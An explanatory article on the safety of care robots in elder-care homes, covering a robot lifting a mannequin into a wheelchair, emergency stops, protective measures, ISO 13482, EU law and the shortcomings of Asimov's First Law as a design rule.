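During a lift, the robot touches the person intentionally, and this contact supports the person's whole body. In November 2026, researchers from Waseda University, the University of Edinburgh and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi presented a lift by AIREC, the wheeled humanoid that had earlier rolled a man onto his side. The robot put its arms under a figure lying on a care bed, lifted the figure, turned and set it down in a wheelchair, with nobody assisting. The researchers' paper, *Into My Arms* (2026), is about the autonomous transport of objects and humans.

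The "elderly person" that the robot AIREC lifted into a wheelchair was a mannequin. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, in *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅* (2026), it was 155 centimetres tall and weighed 15 kilograms, and the researchers had loosely fastened its wrists and knees to make it easier to handle. AIREC's shoulder motors are too weak for people above about 50 kilograms. The robot had learned the movement in simulation by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries many actions and keeps those that earn a high score. The real robot then carried out the movement in open loop, meaning it followed the planned path without using sensor readings to correct it.

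Open-loop control, in which the robot replays a fixed movement, can work for a mannequin that lies where the plan expects it and stays limp. But a resident may stiffen with fright, grab the bed rail, or slide because her nightdress is smooth. A carer who feels the weight shift quickly changes her grip or puts the resident back down, but a robot under open-loop control does neither. The researchers have yet to complete a hardware test in which the robot uses sensor readings to correct its movement throughout.

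Stronger motors alone would not make lifting safe, because the way a robot holds a person can also put her at risk. The first version of RIKEN's RIBA could already lift a patient of up to 61 kilograms from a bed to a wheelchair and back, according to Asia Research News. In *Estimation of Care Receiver's Position Based on Tactile Information*, Mori, Ikeura and Ding (2014) note that a person being lifted by a two-armed robot may feel pain or become unstable, depending on her position. They developed a way to estimate that position from touch sensors.

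AIREC's developers have also worked on using sensor data to control how the robot helps a patient sit up from lying down. The project page *Moonshot goal3, AIREC* describes a neural network that uses camera images and the robot's joint positions, combined with impedance control, in which software makes the arm yield to a push like a spring. Miyake, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Predictive Learning with Proprioceptive and Visual Attention*, found that the network focused on the neck area and the left bed rail, which helped it adapt to beds of different heights. The patient was again a mannequin.

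Tests on a mannequin cannot show whether a lift hurts, and the limits for brief collisions are of little use for judging the pressure of being carried. Bessler and colleagues cite a finding that pressure at half the pain threshold becomes painful if it continues for a few minutes. Pressure all the way round a limb, as from a strap, hurts at about a twentieth of the pressure at which a small blunt probe hurts. Healthy people begin to feel pain from such a strap at about 16 to 34 kilopascals, and people with chronic pain at about 10 to 18. A lift takes less time than a session in a strapped-on machine, but Japanese carers lift patients about 40 times a day on average, and one resident may need several of those lifts.

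Experience with real patients comes mainly from rehabilitation machines. Bessler and colleagues counted about 17 harmful events per 100 people who trained in stationary robotic walking machines. Most affected skin, other soft tissue, muscles, bones or joints, and they ranged from reddened skin and discomfort to open wounds and one broken shin bone. These machines hold patients in harnesses and straps under professional supervision, so the rate does not apply to AIREC. But these injuries do show that a machine can hurt people in normal operation, without any collision.

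A trial with a person would therefore need evidence on at least three things that the mannequin test did not cover: whether the robot can hold the weight with a safety margin, whether it can detect the body slipping or resisting, and whether it can put the person down safely if something goes wrong at any point in the movement.

### Humanoids and the emergency stop

On most industrial machines, an emergency stop cuts power to the motors, and the machine comes to rest where it is. A humanoid that balances on two legs would collapse if it lost power this way. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, distinguish robots that stay upright when switched off from robots that stay upright only under active control. A four-wheeled base belongs to the first group because its centre of mass always lies above the area between its wheels. A walking humanoid belongs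 to the second because it has to keep moving its feet, ankles and hips to avoid falling over.

The average humanoid in Prather and Keller's database is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms. They warn that it may trap anyone it falls on, including an elderly person. If its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, it releases roughly 500 joules. Only part of that energy would go into the person underneath, but even a hundredth of it would be more than ten times the permitted amount, which is the 0.39 joules that the tissue absorbed in the chest example.

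If a walking robot behaves strangely next to a resident, a nurse who presses the emergency stop button could make it fall on the resident. It would be safer for the robot to step away from people, sit or kneel, and then switch off. But this requires working motors, sensors and software, and a fault in one of these may be the reason for stopping the robot. Bessler and colleagues report that some exoskeletons have a "graceful collapse" for power failures, in which they sink slowly while attached to the person they have to protect. A free-standing humanoid can sink in any direction, including onto a resident.

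AIREC avoids the balance problem by driving on wheels, but it can still stop during a lift. If its arm motors lose power, the arms sink with the resident in them unless brakes lock the joints. If the brakes lock, the resident is left hanging, perhaps with pressure on the chest, until staff free them. Staff therefore need to be able to lower the arms by hand, and a carer working alone at night has to know how.

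### What protective measures leave uncovered

**Low mass and low speed** reduce the energy of a collision, even if a camera fails, but they do not limit the force of a steady push. A robot moving at five centimetres per second can still tip a resident over or crush a foot if its motors keep driving, so it also needs a cap on motor force. Low mass also conflicts with lifting. *Body and control system for smart robots*, from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, calls existing robot hardware extremely hard and heavy and describes plans for a soft body that could still support a person's full weight. Until such a body exists, a robot light enough to bump into people harmlessly will probably be too light to hold up a resident who feels dizzy.

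**Soft covers** spread the force over a larger area and make the contact springier. If a cover is as soft as the chest itself, the combined stiffness in the formula halves and the permitted speed rises from 0.46 to about 0.66 metres per second, as long as the foam does not compress completely. A padded robot still passes on its momentum, so it can push somebody over almost as easily as a hard one. Covers also tend to end at the gripper, and Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi stress that protection has to include the gripper and other nearby equipment. Padding is rare on humanoids. All but two of the models in Prather and Keller's database had shells of hard metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

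**Force sensing** lets a robot stop or pull back when it touches something. This protects residents well against being trapped, but less well against the initial impact. In Han's pendulum experiment, the force peaked on average 29 to 41 milliseconds after contact began, depending on the body part and the shape of the surface. A robot would have to detect the contact and slow its arm within that time to reduce the peak much. Pulling back can also be wrong, because a resident who stumbles and grabs the arm produces a sudden force that may look like a collision, and a robot that retreats then removes her support.

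**Control software** can make a robot arm respond to a push as if the arm were lighter than it is. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi developed such a controller, based on impedance control, so that industrial arms could move faster within the ISO limits. A care robot could instead keep its speed the same and use the method to reduce the force on a resident. Other controllers limit the energy a robot can use in each movement. Zanella and colleagues caution that limiting total energy is not enough, because a robot can release the permitted amount quickly enough to make a sudden, dangerous movement. All of these methods also depend on the controller working properly, whereas a physically light arm stays light even if the software crashes.

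**Keeping distance** is the only one of these measures intended to prevent contact altogether. Laser scanners, cameras or other sensors detect people, and the robot slows as they approach and stops when they are very near. A scanner that covers only one horizontal plane may miss a hand reaching down from above or a foot sticking out under a blanket. A resident can also get up from a chair and step into the robot's path before it can stop. A robot that stops for everyone may block the corridor for much of the day. For a walking humanoid, a safe distance would have to exceed its height, since it could fall in any direction. A resident taking a cup of tea from a robot has to come within reach of its gripper, so over the last half-metre her protection depends on the robot's speed, force and shape.

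## Acceptable risk in safety standards and law

A resident who takes a cup from a robot's gripper runs some risk, because no padding or speed limit can make an accident impossible. Safety standards for machines require designers to reduce risk to an acceptable level, since a working machine could not meet an absolute ban on harm. Zanella and colleagues point out that a robot could trivially avoid unsafe behaviour by staying switched off, but in a care home even that could harm a resident who is waiting for the robot to bring her inhaler.

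Guide 51, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish for people who write standards, defines tolerable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". It sets no number for acceptable risk. Engineers can estimate how often a robot will knock somebody over, but deciding whether that is too often takes a value judgement.

### Reducing one hazard step by step

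ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, describes how designers should assess and reduce risk. They first define the machine's intended use and the misuse they can reasonably foresee, such as a resident sitting on the robot. They then list the hazards, estimate the risk from each and decide whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, they reduce it and repeat the assessment, because a remedy can create a new hazard. They must try inherently safe design first, then protective measures, and rely on information for users only for the risk that remains.

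Inherently safe design changes the machine itself. For example, a 60-kilogram delivery robot might drive down a corridor at one metre per second while residents come out of their rooms with walking frames. Designers could choose motors and gears that limit it to 0.5 metres per second, which would cut its maximum kinetic energy from 30 joules to 7.5. They could also round off its edges and make it tall enough for residents to see over their walking frames.

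The next step is to add protective measures, such as a scanner that detects people and applies the brakes. Suppose the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and then slows by one metre per second every second, gently enough to keep drinks upright. It needs 0.7 metres to stop from the higher speed and about 0.23 from the lower one. If a resident steps out half a metre ahead and stands still, the faster robot hits her at about 0.63 metres per second, while the slower one, with the same scanner, stops more than 25 centimetres short.

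Information for use deals with the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the first two steps. The manual can give a minimum corridor width, tell staff to clean the scanner, and advise against running the robot when everyone is walking to lunch. These instructions depend on a busy carer having read them, and a resident with dementia will not follow a warning label. Designers therefore can't keep the robot fast and just tell the home to clear the corridor. Reminding staff to switch a monitor back on has the same weakness.

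Protective measures also depend on working electronics. ISO 13849, a standard on control systems whose approach ISO 13482 adopts, sets a required performance level from *a* to *e* based on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm. In a warehouse, designers might expect a collision to bruise a worker who is often nearby but can usually step aside. That requires level *b*, which allows less than one dangerous failure of the scanner system per 100,000 hours. In the care-home corridor, the resident could break a hip and can't step aside. That requires level *e*, or less than one failure per 10 million hours, so the same robot would need a scanner system about a hundred times as reliable. ISO 13482 has its own requirements for particular safety functions, so the level for a real robot may differ.

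### ISO 13482 and its revision

ISO 13482 is the main international standard for robots that assist people outside factories. The current edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers three types. A mobile servant robot moves around and does tasks such as fetching a drink, as Lio does. A physical assistant robot supports or strengthens a person's body, like the lifting aids that some carers wear. A person carrier robot transports somebody, as a self-driving wheelchair would. The standard excludes toys, medical devices, industrial and military robots, and machines that fly, travel on water or go faster than 20 kilometres per hour.

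The ISO standard's list of hazards covers more than collisions, including incorrect autonomous decisions and people failing to notice the robot. It gives much less guidance on the impacts a body can withstand. According to the standard, no exhaustive and internationally recognised data on pain or injury from impacts existed when it was published, and ISO left fuller figures for groups such as elderly people to possible future editions. A manufacturer can therefore meet the standard without an agreed limit on how hard a robot may bump into an elderly resident.

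In mid-2026 ISO still listed the second edition of ISO 13482 as under development. National standards bodies voted on a draft between August and November 2024, and the catalogue entry for ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* gives 24 July 2025 as the date it was registered for formal approval. The testing company Intertek already advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, but this does not establish that ISO has published the new edition. The 2014 edition remains current until ISO publishes its replacement.

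ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the draft put to the vote, shows what is likely to change, although the final text may differ. It widens the scope from personal care robots to service robots in personal and professional use. It also adds requirements for wearable robots, cybersecurity and robots that ride in lifts, and gives mental stress its own heading. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of public views on robots for wellbeing, criticises the 2014 edition because it does not appear to address psychological and emotional safety. The new heading may partly address this gap.

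The draft also drops the clauses on person carriers and says it has no requirements for transporting people, so it could leave a gap for a lifting robot such as AIREC. It defines a hazardous force as one that creates an unacceptable risk, so designers still have to work out how many newtons that is. A footnote tells them to consider whether the data in two supporting standards, one on people's approach speeds and one on ergonomics, suit elderly users.

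One reason for the revision is that the 2014 requirements did not fully reflect the limits of the market for robot parts, according to *Robotics*, a notice of the project from BSI, the British standards body. A requirement that no available sensor can meet is of little use, but if a committee adapts its requirements to the parts on sale, the acceptable level of risk depends partly on what manufacturers can buy.

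### Fixed limits or the designer's judgement

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision leaves the hardest problems unresolved. In an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that the robot changes what a person does, which in turn changes what the robot perceives and does next. For example, a resident might speed up because a robot is behind her and then lose her balance. Testing the robot alone would miss such hazards. Lee objects that the standard recognises them but has no binding pass criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for them.

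ISO has a separate technical report on test methods for these robots, which StandICT.eu's *Robotics — Application of ISO 13482* summarises, so the criticism is too strong if it means that no tests exist. However, the manufacturer uses its own risk assessment to decide which tests and settings are appropriate, and may conclude that tests outside the report are acceptable. This supports a narrower version of Lee's point, because two makers could both follow the standard and test their robots on very different people. Enforcement is also a job for governments, since ISO cannot take a robot off the market.

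There are good reasons to leave choices to designers. The draft notes that risks vary with the type of robot, its purpose and the way people install and operate it. A force limit low enough for a robot that delivers towels would prevent another robot from holding up a resident who feels dizzy. A single figure might also look more certain than the evidence allows, as the pain limits for industrial robots do when applied to frail people. Standards for industrial robots have also moved towards leaving choices to designers. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 had six fairly prescriptive paragraphs on risk assessment, and the 2025 edition has a single requirement to follow ISO 12100.

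This freedom works best for experienced companies. Newcomers to care robots find it hard to choose safety measures from a risk assessment of their own product, according to Kajitani (2025), in *ロボット介護機器の安全基準ガイドライン策定に関する研究開発*, the final report of a Japanese government-funded project on safety guidelines. Designers are also judging the safety of their own product, and a stricter judgment costs their employer money. Standards could reasonably leave the design open but specify more of the testing, including how frail a person the robot must be safe for. A maker could then choose between a lighter arm and a better sensor, but could not test the robot as if its users were healthy forty-year-olds.

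Lee's proposal also concerns who makes these decisions. Older adults are often the main intended users of care robots, yet the working groups that shape the standard do not systematically include them. Lee asks, "Whose gait sets the baseline?" Research offers limited help with this issue. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focus on physical safety, with less work on standards or on social and ethical questions.

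### Legal duties and dates

ISO standards are voluntary, but once the European Commission lists one in the EU's Official Journal, a maker that follows it can presume that its robot meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The 2024 draft has annexes that relate it to both the current EU machinery law and the one that will replace it.

| EU law | When it applies | What it means for a care robot |
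|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | since 26 May 2021 | applies if the maker intends a medical purpose |
| New Product Liability Directive | products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | compensation for injury from a defect, including one in software |
| Machinery Directive | until 19 January 2027 | present safety duties of the maker |
| Machinery Regulation | from 20 January 2027 | replaces the directive and adds rules on machine learning |
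| AI Act, high-risk duties for AI in products | from 2 August 2028 | risk management, human oversight and records |

The Machinery Regulation requires makers, in this order, to eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible, protect people from those they can't eliminate, and inform users of what remains. "As far as possible" is arguably stricter than "acceptable", because makers must reduce even a small risk further if they easily can. An independent body must assess any system that learns from data, has "self-evolving" behaviour and performs a safety function, such as detecting people in the robot's path.

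The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. As adopted in 2024, the Act treats such AI as high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an independent assessment. Industry had pressed for machinery to be regulated under machinery law alone, so a robot maker has to check in the amended text which of the two laws governs its AI.

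Whether medical-device law covers a care robot depends mainly on what the maker intends the robot to do. A robot sold to carry water is ordinary machinery, but the same robot sold to monitor a heart condition or compensate for a disability may be a medical device and need clinical evidence. Many care robots are close to the boundary between the two categories, including the one that checks vital signs at night in the Banqiao home. The draft of ISO 13482 applies to a robot with several intended uses if at least one is within its scope, so a single robot may have to satisfy both the standard and medical-device law.

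Japan relies more on voluntary guidance. Kajitani's project produced safety guides for three groups of care devices: transfer aids that carers wear, other transfer aids, and motorised aids for walking outdoors. The guides give measurable safety targets and test methods, and the project has drafted national standards from them. The draft standard for wearable aids is on hold until ISO 13482 is revised. None of the guides covers robots that fetch objects.

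Japan has had a separate national standard for mobile servant robots with an arm, *JIS B 8446-4* (2025), since January 2025. It includes example tests for collisions and for driving over a person's foot. It applies only to robots that stay upright without power, which excludes walking humanoids, and like ISO 13482 it excludes medical devices. It covers robots with a kinetic energy of up to 1,235 joules, the energy of a 320-kilogram machine moving at 10 kilometres per hour. This limit only defines which robots the standard covers, and a collision at that energy would be catastrophic for a resident.

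### What the maker and the care home each have to do

The manufacturer has most of the formal duties because only the manufacturer can change the design. It has to assess the risks, build and test the robot, document the results and write instructions that describe the residual risk. ISO 13482 places its requirements on the manufacturer and the supplier, and a care home can't fulfil those requirements for them.

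The maker had to make assumptions about things the home controls, such as who lives on the corridor, how wide it is and who is on duty at night. Japan's *JIS Y 1001* (2026), which adopts the international standard ISO 31101, calls for organisations that run service robots to manage the residual risk through their own safety management system, with plans for emergencies and consideration for bystanders. The maker has to supply suitable information, and the home should ask about anything unclear before using the robot and report what it learns in operation. Few facilities in the 2021 Japanese survey said they told the maker about near misses, so the duty to report would change what many homes do.

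A care home can also take on a manufacturer's duties without intending to. Under the Machinery Regulation, whoever substantially modifies a machine becomes its manufacturer for the part affected. Repainting a robot would not count, but fitting a longer arm might if it made the robot prone to tipping over. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, organisations that use these systems will have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee them and report serious incidents.

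### Acceptable to whom?

Machine safety developed largely in factories, where the people at risk are paid, trained and usually able to step aside. In a care home, a robot can benefit some people while putting others at risk. The Banqiao robot saves staff time, but a resident who meets it in the corridor may gain nothing directly, and she can't avoid the corridor because she lives there. She may also be unable to understand the risk well enough to agree to it.

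An average can hide differences in risk between residents. Suppose a care home has 80 residents, each of whom passes the robot ten times a day, and one pass in a million causes an injury. There would be about one injury every three and a half years, and the average resident's yearly chance of injury would be 0.37%. If all the injuries happened to eight residents with poor sight and walking frames, the yearly chance for each of them would be about 3.7%. A home might accept the first risk in return for quicker deliveries, but not the second.

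Defenders of the robot can reply that care homes already impose risks like this. Staff push laundry trolleys and medicine carts down the same corridors without asking each resident for permission. The time saved can also benefit residents as well as the operator, since a carer who no longer has to fetch nappies can walk with a resident who would otherwise go alone. This is a good argument if the time saved goes back to residents. If the home instead has fewer staff on at night, which Japan's relaxed bonus rules make easier for homes with monitors, residents bear the robot's risk and also get less help.

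Residents may also object to things an injury count leaves out. The residents Zhong and Schmiedel interviewed were willing to let a robot overtake them as long as it did not push them aside. A gentle push that hurts nobody would pass most risk assessments. Participants in *Who Owns The Robot?* asked how they would know a robot was safe, and wanted makers to test it on a diverse range of people.

A home should therefore estimate the risk separately for the residents most likely to be hurt, and compare it with the risk they face without the robot. It should also record how staff use the time the robot saves, and show the figures to residents and relatives before the robot arrives. If the risk is acceptable for most residents but too high for a half-blind man on blood thinners, the home can change the robot's route or hours. If that is not enough, it should keep the robot off his corridor, even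 if staff then have to carry the supplies.

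## The First Law as a rule for care robots

Safety standards allow a robot to put residents at some risk if the risk is acceptable. Relatives may want a stricter rule, that a robot must never harm the person it looks after. The best-known rule of this kind is the First Law that Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots in the 1942 short story "Runaround". It forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. It overrides the Second Law, which requires robots to obey orders, and the Third, which requires them to protect themselves.

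Asimov meant his laws as a literary device to show the flaws in such a system, according to *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020). Engineers have still used them. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes researchers using the laws, "despite their obvious shortcomings", as a test code for a robot that heads off people walking towards danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reprints them among written constitutions for robots. A broader version of the First Law is worth testing for care homes. Here, a first-law constraint means any design rule that forbids harm to humans absolutely, ahead of every other goal.

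### Two rules and the argument for them

The First Law contains two rules. The injury rule forbids the robot to hurt anyone, and the inaction rule forbids it to let anyone come to harm that it could have prevented. A robot can nearly always obey the injury rule by standing still, but doing so may break the inaction rule. The inaction rule also has no natural limit. A robot delivering towels would have to abandon them whenever a resident two rooms away tried to get out of bed alone.

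The First Law's ban on injuring people covers harm from the robot's body, while its ban on allowing harm through inaction applies when, for example, the robot fails to bring a resident's inhaler. Harm from objects the robot delivers is harder to classify. If a resident cuts himself with scissors the robot brought, people could reasonably disagree about whether the robot injured him or only allowed him to come to harm.

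The argument for building both rules into a care robot has five premises:

1. Nothing a care robot does for a resident matters as much as keeping her from harm.
2. If harm matters that much, the robot should never trade any of it for another goal.
3. The robot can always find an action that complies.
4. Its sensors and software can recognise people and predict harm well enough to apply the rules.
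5. The robot is the right place for the rules, because its software chooses its movements.

If all five are true, makers should build the First Law into care robots. A rule without exceptions also has practical advantages, since it is easy to explain to relatives and nobody can persuade the robot to break it on a short-staffed night. But the robot cannot always follow the rule, even when the request is ordinary.

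### A cup of hot tea

A resident with a weak grip asks the robot for hot tea. She may spill it and scald herself if the robot brings it, or get up to make it herself and fall if the robot refuses. Suppose one delivery in 2,000 ends in a scald and one refusal in 1,000 ends in a fall. If handing her the cup counts as the robot's own act, the First Law forbids the robot to bring the tea, because doing so could injure her, and also forbids it to refuse, because its inaction could allow her to come to harm.

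The robot has other options that are probably safer than serving hot tea in an open cup, but each still carries some risk. It could bring lukewarm tea, but the resident may send it back and get up after all. It could use a cup with a lid, but lids can come loose. It could call a carer, who may take ten minutes to arrive or may have to leave another resident half-dressed on the edge of a bed. Under a rule that forbids any chance of harm, a one-in-a-million risk counts the same as a one-in-ten risk, so the rule forbids all of these options, along with doing nothing.

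Other writers have found the same problem with medicines and driverless cars. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of a patient who can be harmed by a medicine's side effects or by going without it. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* describes a driverless car that will not shift into gear because leaving the driveway carries some risk of injuring someone.

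The robot has to decide whether to bring the tea before anyone knows if she will be scalded. A defender could reply that the law covers only harm, not risk, so bringing the tea is wrong only if she is scalded, but the robot can't apply that test in advance. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) describes three ways an absolute prohibition can deal with uncertainty. It can apply whenever there is any chance of the forbidden result, which rules out almost every action. It can apply only when the result is certain, which almost never happens, so a care robot could hand boiling tea to a woman with shaking hands because she might not spill it. Or it can apply when the probability of the result is above some threshold.

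The example also undermines the premise that a robot should never accept harm in exchange for anything else. Even if preventing harm comes before every other goal, the robot still has to accept one risk of harm to avoid another.

### Four ways to repair the law

Dropping the inaction rule removes the contradiction, because a robot that stays in its dock injures nobody. But the robot would then have no duty to report a fall or deliver an inhaler. If designers added those jobs back as goals ranked below the injury rule, the robot would still never do them, because every delivery has some chance of injuring someone and staying in the dock has almost none.

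**Setting a probability threshold** would let the robot leave its dock. According to Stockholm University's description of a research project on rights and risk, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson turned to a threshold for a similar reason, to avoid the paralysis that follows if people have an absolute right not to be put at risk.

Suppose the rule forbids any action with more than a one-in-1,000 chance of injury. It then permits serving a cup of tea, which carries a one-in-2,000 chance of a scald. But Huemer shows that permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. Three cups together carry a chance of about 1.5 in 1,000, so a plan to serve tea with all three meals breaks the rule. At four cups a day, the chance of at least one scald in a year is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^1,460, or about 52%.

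Some philosophers think thresholds or strict priorities can survive this kind of problem. *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) defends a threshold for absolute prohibitions, and *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. A simpler engineering answer is to limit the risk per resident per year. If a home accepts a 1% yearly chance of a scald for someone who drinks four cups a day, no more than about one cup in 146,000 may scald her. Engineers would need some 440,000 deliveries without a scald to show this with 95% confidence. The limit is useful, but it is no longer the First Law, because the maker accepts a certain number of scalds, as it would under a safety standard.

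**Ranking harms by severity** lets the robot choose the less serious harm. But a strict ranking brings back the problem of tiny probabilities. If death always outranks burns, the robot should let ten residents get burned to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of a death. Designers therefore have to multiply severity by probability. If a scald scores 4 points and a fall scores 10, the expected harm is 4/2,000 = 0.002 for bringing the tea and 10/1,000 = 0.01 for refusing, so the robot should bring it. If the resident's hands shook so badly that one cup in 100 scalded her, the expected harm of bringing it would rise to 0.04, and the robot should find another way.

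Weighing also explains why a compromise can be the best choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a doctor who can treat a patient's skin complaint with three drugs. One will relieve it, one will cure it and one will kill him, but she can't tell the last two apart. She should prescribe the drug that gives relief, even though it is certain not to be the best of the three. Similarly, warm tea in a lidded cup may disappoint the resident, but it avoids the worst outcomes.

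However, weighing harms gives up the absolute protection that made the law attractive. A large enough benefit to other residents could justify injuring one resident. Somebody also has to decide how many scalds are as bad as one broken hip, and residents may not agree with the robot maker's answer.

**Counting only foreseeable harm** excludes freak accidents, such as an undamaged cup that shatters for no apparent reason. It doesn't help with the tea, because a nurse would expect spills and falls. It also creates a bad incentive if "foreseeable" means foreseeable by the robot's software. A robot that can't detect a tremor could serve hot tea to someone who has one, while a robot with better sensors could not. Designers can avoid this by asking what a competent person would foresee, as safety standards do with foreseeable misuse. But then people make the important judgement during design, and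 the robot follows the more specific rules they write.

### "Don't disturb" and "restore"

In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried to turn the First Law into rules of this more specific kind. They worked with a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal. A person lists conditions that the planner must respect, using one of two commands, so Weld and Etzioni didn't try to define harm in general.

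"Don't disturb" requires any protected condition that holds before the robot starts to still hold after every action in the plan. This command overrides human orders. "Restore" is weaker and requires the robot only to put things back by the end, for example by closing drawers it has opened. Human orders override "restore", so the robot may leave a drawer open if the user's goal requires it. Neither command requires the robot to fix problems that existed before it started.

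Their own examples involve deleted computer files, but the method also fits the tea. Suppose the protected condition is that any drink is either out of the resident's reach or cool. The planner considers putting the cup on her table and finds that this would break the rule if the tea is hot. It then has four possible responses:

1. Disavow the problem. If the cup was within her reach from the start, putting it there changes nothing, and the planner can keep the action.
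2. Confront it. Some effects happen only under certain conditions. If driving past her would put the cup within reach only when the tray is open, the planner adds a step to keep the tray closed.
3. Evade it. The planner makes the other half of the condition true, in this case by letting the tea cool first.
4. Refuse the action and look for another way to reach the goal. If there is none, the robot refuses the order.

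Each of these checks takes little computing time, and that time grows with the number of effects an action has and the length of the rule. "Don't disturb" rules never contradict one another, however many a person adds, because a robot that does nothing complies with all of them.

The planner can treat the rules as absolute because Weld and Etzioni assumed that it has complete and correct information, that nothing changes unless the robot changes it, and that every action has a predictable effect. In a care home, though, the resident may reach for the cup while the robot is still holding it. Weld and Etzioni listed the assumptions of a static world and complete information among the most important problems still to solve.

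They were more doubtful about the inaction rule. They considered extending their commands so that an agent would prevent violations by other people, but expected users to find this extremely annoying. An agent might also reject useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. For example, a care robot with a strict duty to prevent falls could spend the whole day patrolling the corridor instead of bringing residents their tea.

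### The robot that had to choose whom to save

Twenty years later, researchers in Bristol and Berlin tested something close to the inaction rule on real robots. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used small wheeled robots called e-pucks in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres, with a virtual square hole 60 centimetres across. Robot A had to reach a goal beyond the hole. Robot H stood in for a human and drove straight towards the hole, which it could not detect.

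Every half-second, a computer simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible moves by A. The researchers illustrated the method with scores of 0 for a safe outcome, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. If H would be equally safe whatever A did, A made a move that was safe for itself. Otherwise, it made the move least dangerous for H, even if this risked a collision.

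On its own, A avoided the hole every time. When the researchers added H, A intercepted it every time, and H's collision avoidance steered it away from the hole. They then added a second stand-in for a human, so that A had two robots to save. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports that over 33 runs A saved one of the two in 16, both in three and neither in 14.

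A had enough time to save at least one robot. Videos showed that A sometimes set off towards one, detected danger to the other, turned round and reached neither in time. Winfield called this dithering. The researchers could have programmed a rule for choosing between the two, but they left it out because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds.

An engineer could reduce the dithering by making the robot finish one rescue before starting another. Making the rescue itself safe for a resident would be harder. A saved H by driving into its path and making it swerve, but a frail resident who swerves may fall. A also had information that a care robot would lack, since the researchers told it where the hole was and an external camera system tracked every robot.

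Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the experiment as a simulation on a five-by-five grid. They used a model checker, a program that examines every possible run, to prove that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that the robot always kept the "humans" from falling into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. They did prove that a "human" never fell in if the robot had detected the danger and had a safe path to that person.

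This version of the inaction rule is more realistic because it requires a rescue only when the robot can reach the person safely. It still doesn't settle what the robot should do when two people need help and it can reach either one but not both. That situation never came up in the simulation because of the way it started.

All of these robots relied on someone else to define who counted as a human. CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, a page by the rescue-robotics researcher Robin Murphy, describes a researcher who told the press that a robot obeyed the First Law because it avoided people, when it actually avoided sources of heat. A robot like that might avoid a hot tea urn but fail to detect a resident under a thick blanket. Sensors have improved a great deal since then, but the anecdote is still a good warning against judging a robot by the name of its safety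 rule.

### Rules for people instead of robots

In 2009, Murphy and the systems engineer David Woods proposed three alternative laws that challenge the premise that the rule should apply to the robot. A robot is a product, so when it hurts someone, people look for whoever built it, set it up or failed to supervise it. Their first law therefore applies to humans, who may not deploy a robot unless the people and the robot together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires robots to respond to people in ways that suit those people's roles. The third gives a robot enough autonomy to protect itself, provided it can hand over control smoothly.

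These laws suit care homes better than Asimov's. They cover the training of night staff and the choice of corridor, which a rule inside the robot can't control. A robot that responds to people's roles could accept a request for tea from anyone but take orders about medicines only from a nurse. The laws also emphasize handing over control, which is relevant to the earlier case of a lifting robot that stops with a resident in its arms.

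The best objection is that a law for organisations doesn't specify what a robot should do in the half-second after a cup starts to tip. Someone still has to program that response, and "the highest standards" may not help if they let the designer set the limits for frail people. A smooth handover also requires someone to take control, and at night the only carer on the floor may be busy with another resident. Murphy and Woods could fairly reply that the home should not have deployed the robot under those conditions. Their laws are therefore most useful before a robot arrives, when people can still change the staffing, the task or the machine, but the robot's software still needs rules of its own.

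### A resident's right to take risks

The premise that preventing harm matters most is also open to dispute. In a 2017 essay for The Conversation, the philosopher Tom Sorell argued that the First Law suits a robot whose main goal is to keep an elderly person safe. But many assistive robots are meant to help people live independently for longer, and these robots must, within limits, let their owners take risks.

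Sorell describes an elderly woman who wants to go for a steep walk. She can rationally prefer living with the effects of a fall to having others monitor her and shield her from every danger. A robot that lets her go breaks the First Law. Sorell thinks that as long as only minor injury results, robots and relatives should respect a competent adult's decision, without stopping her or telling anyone else.

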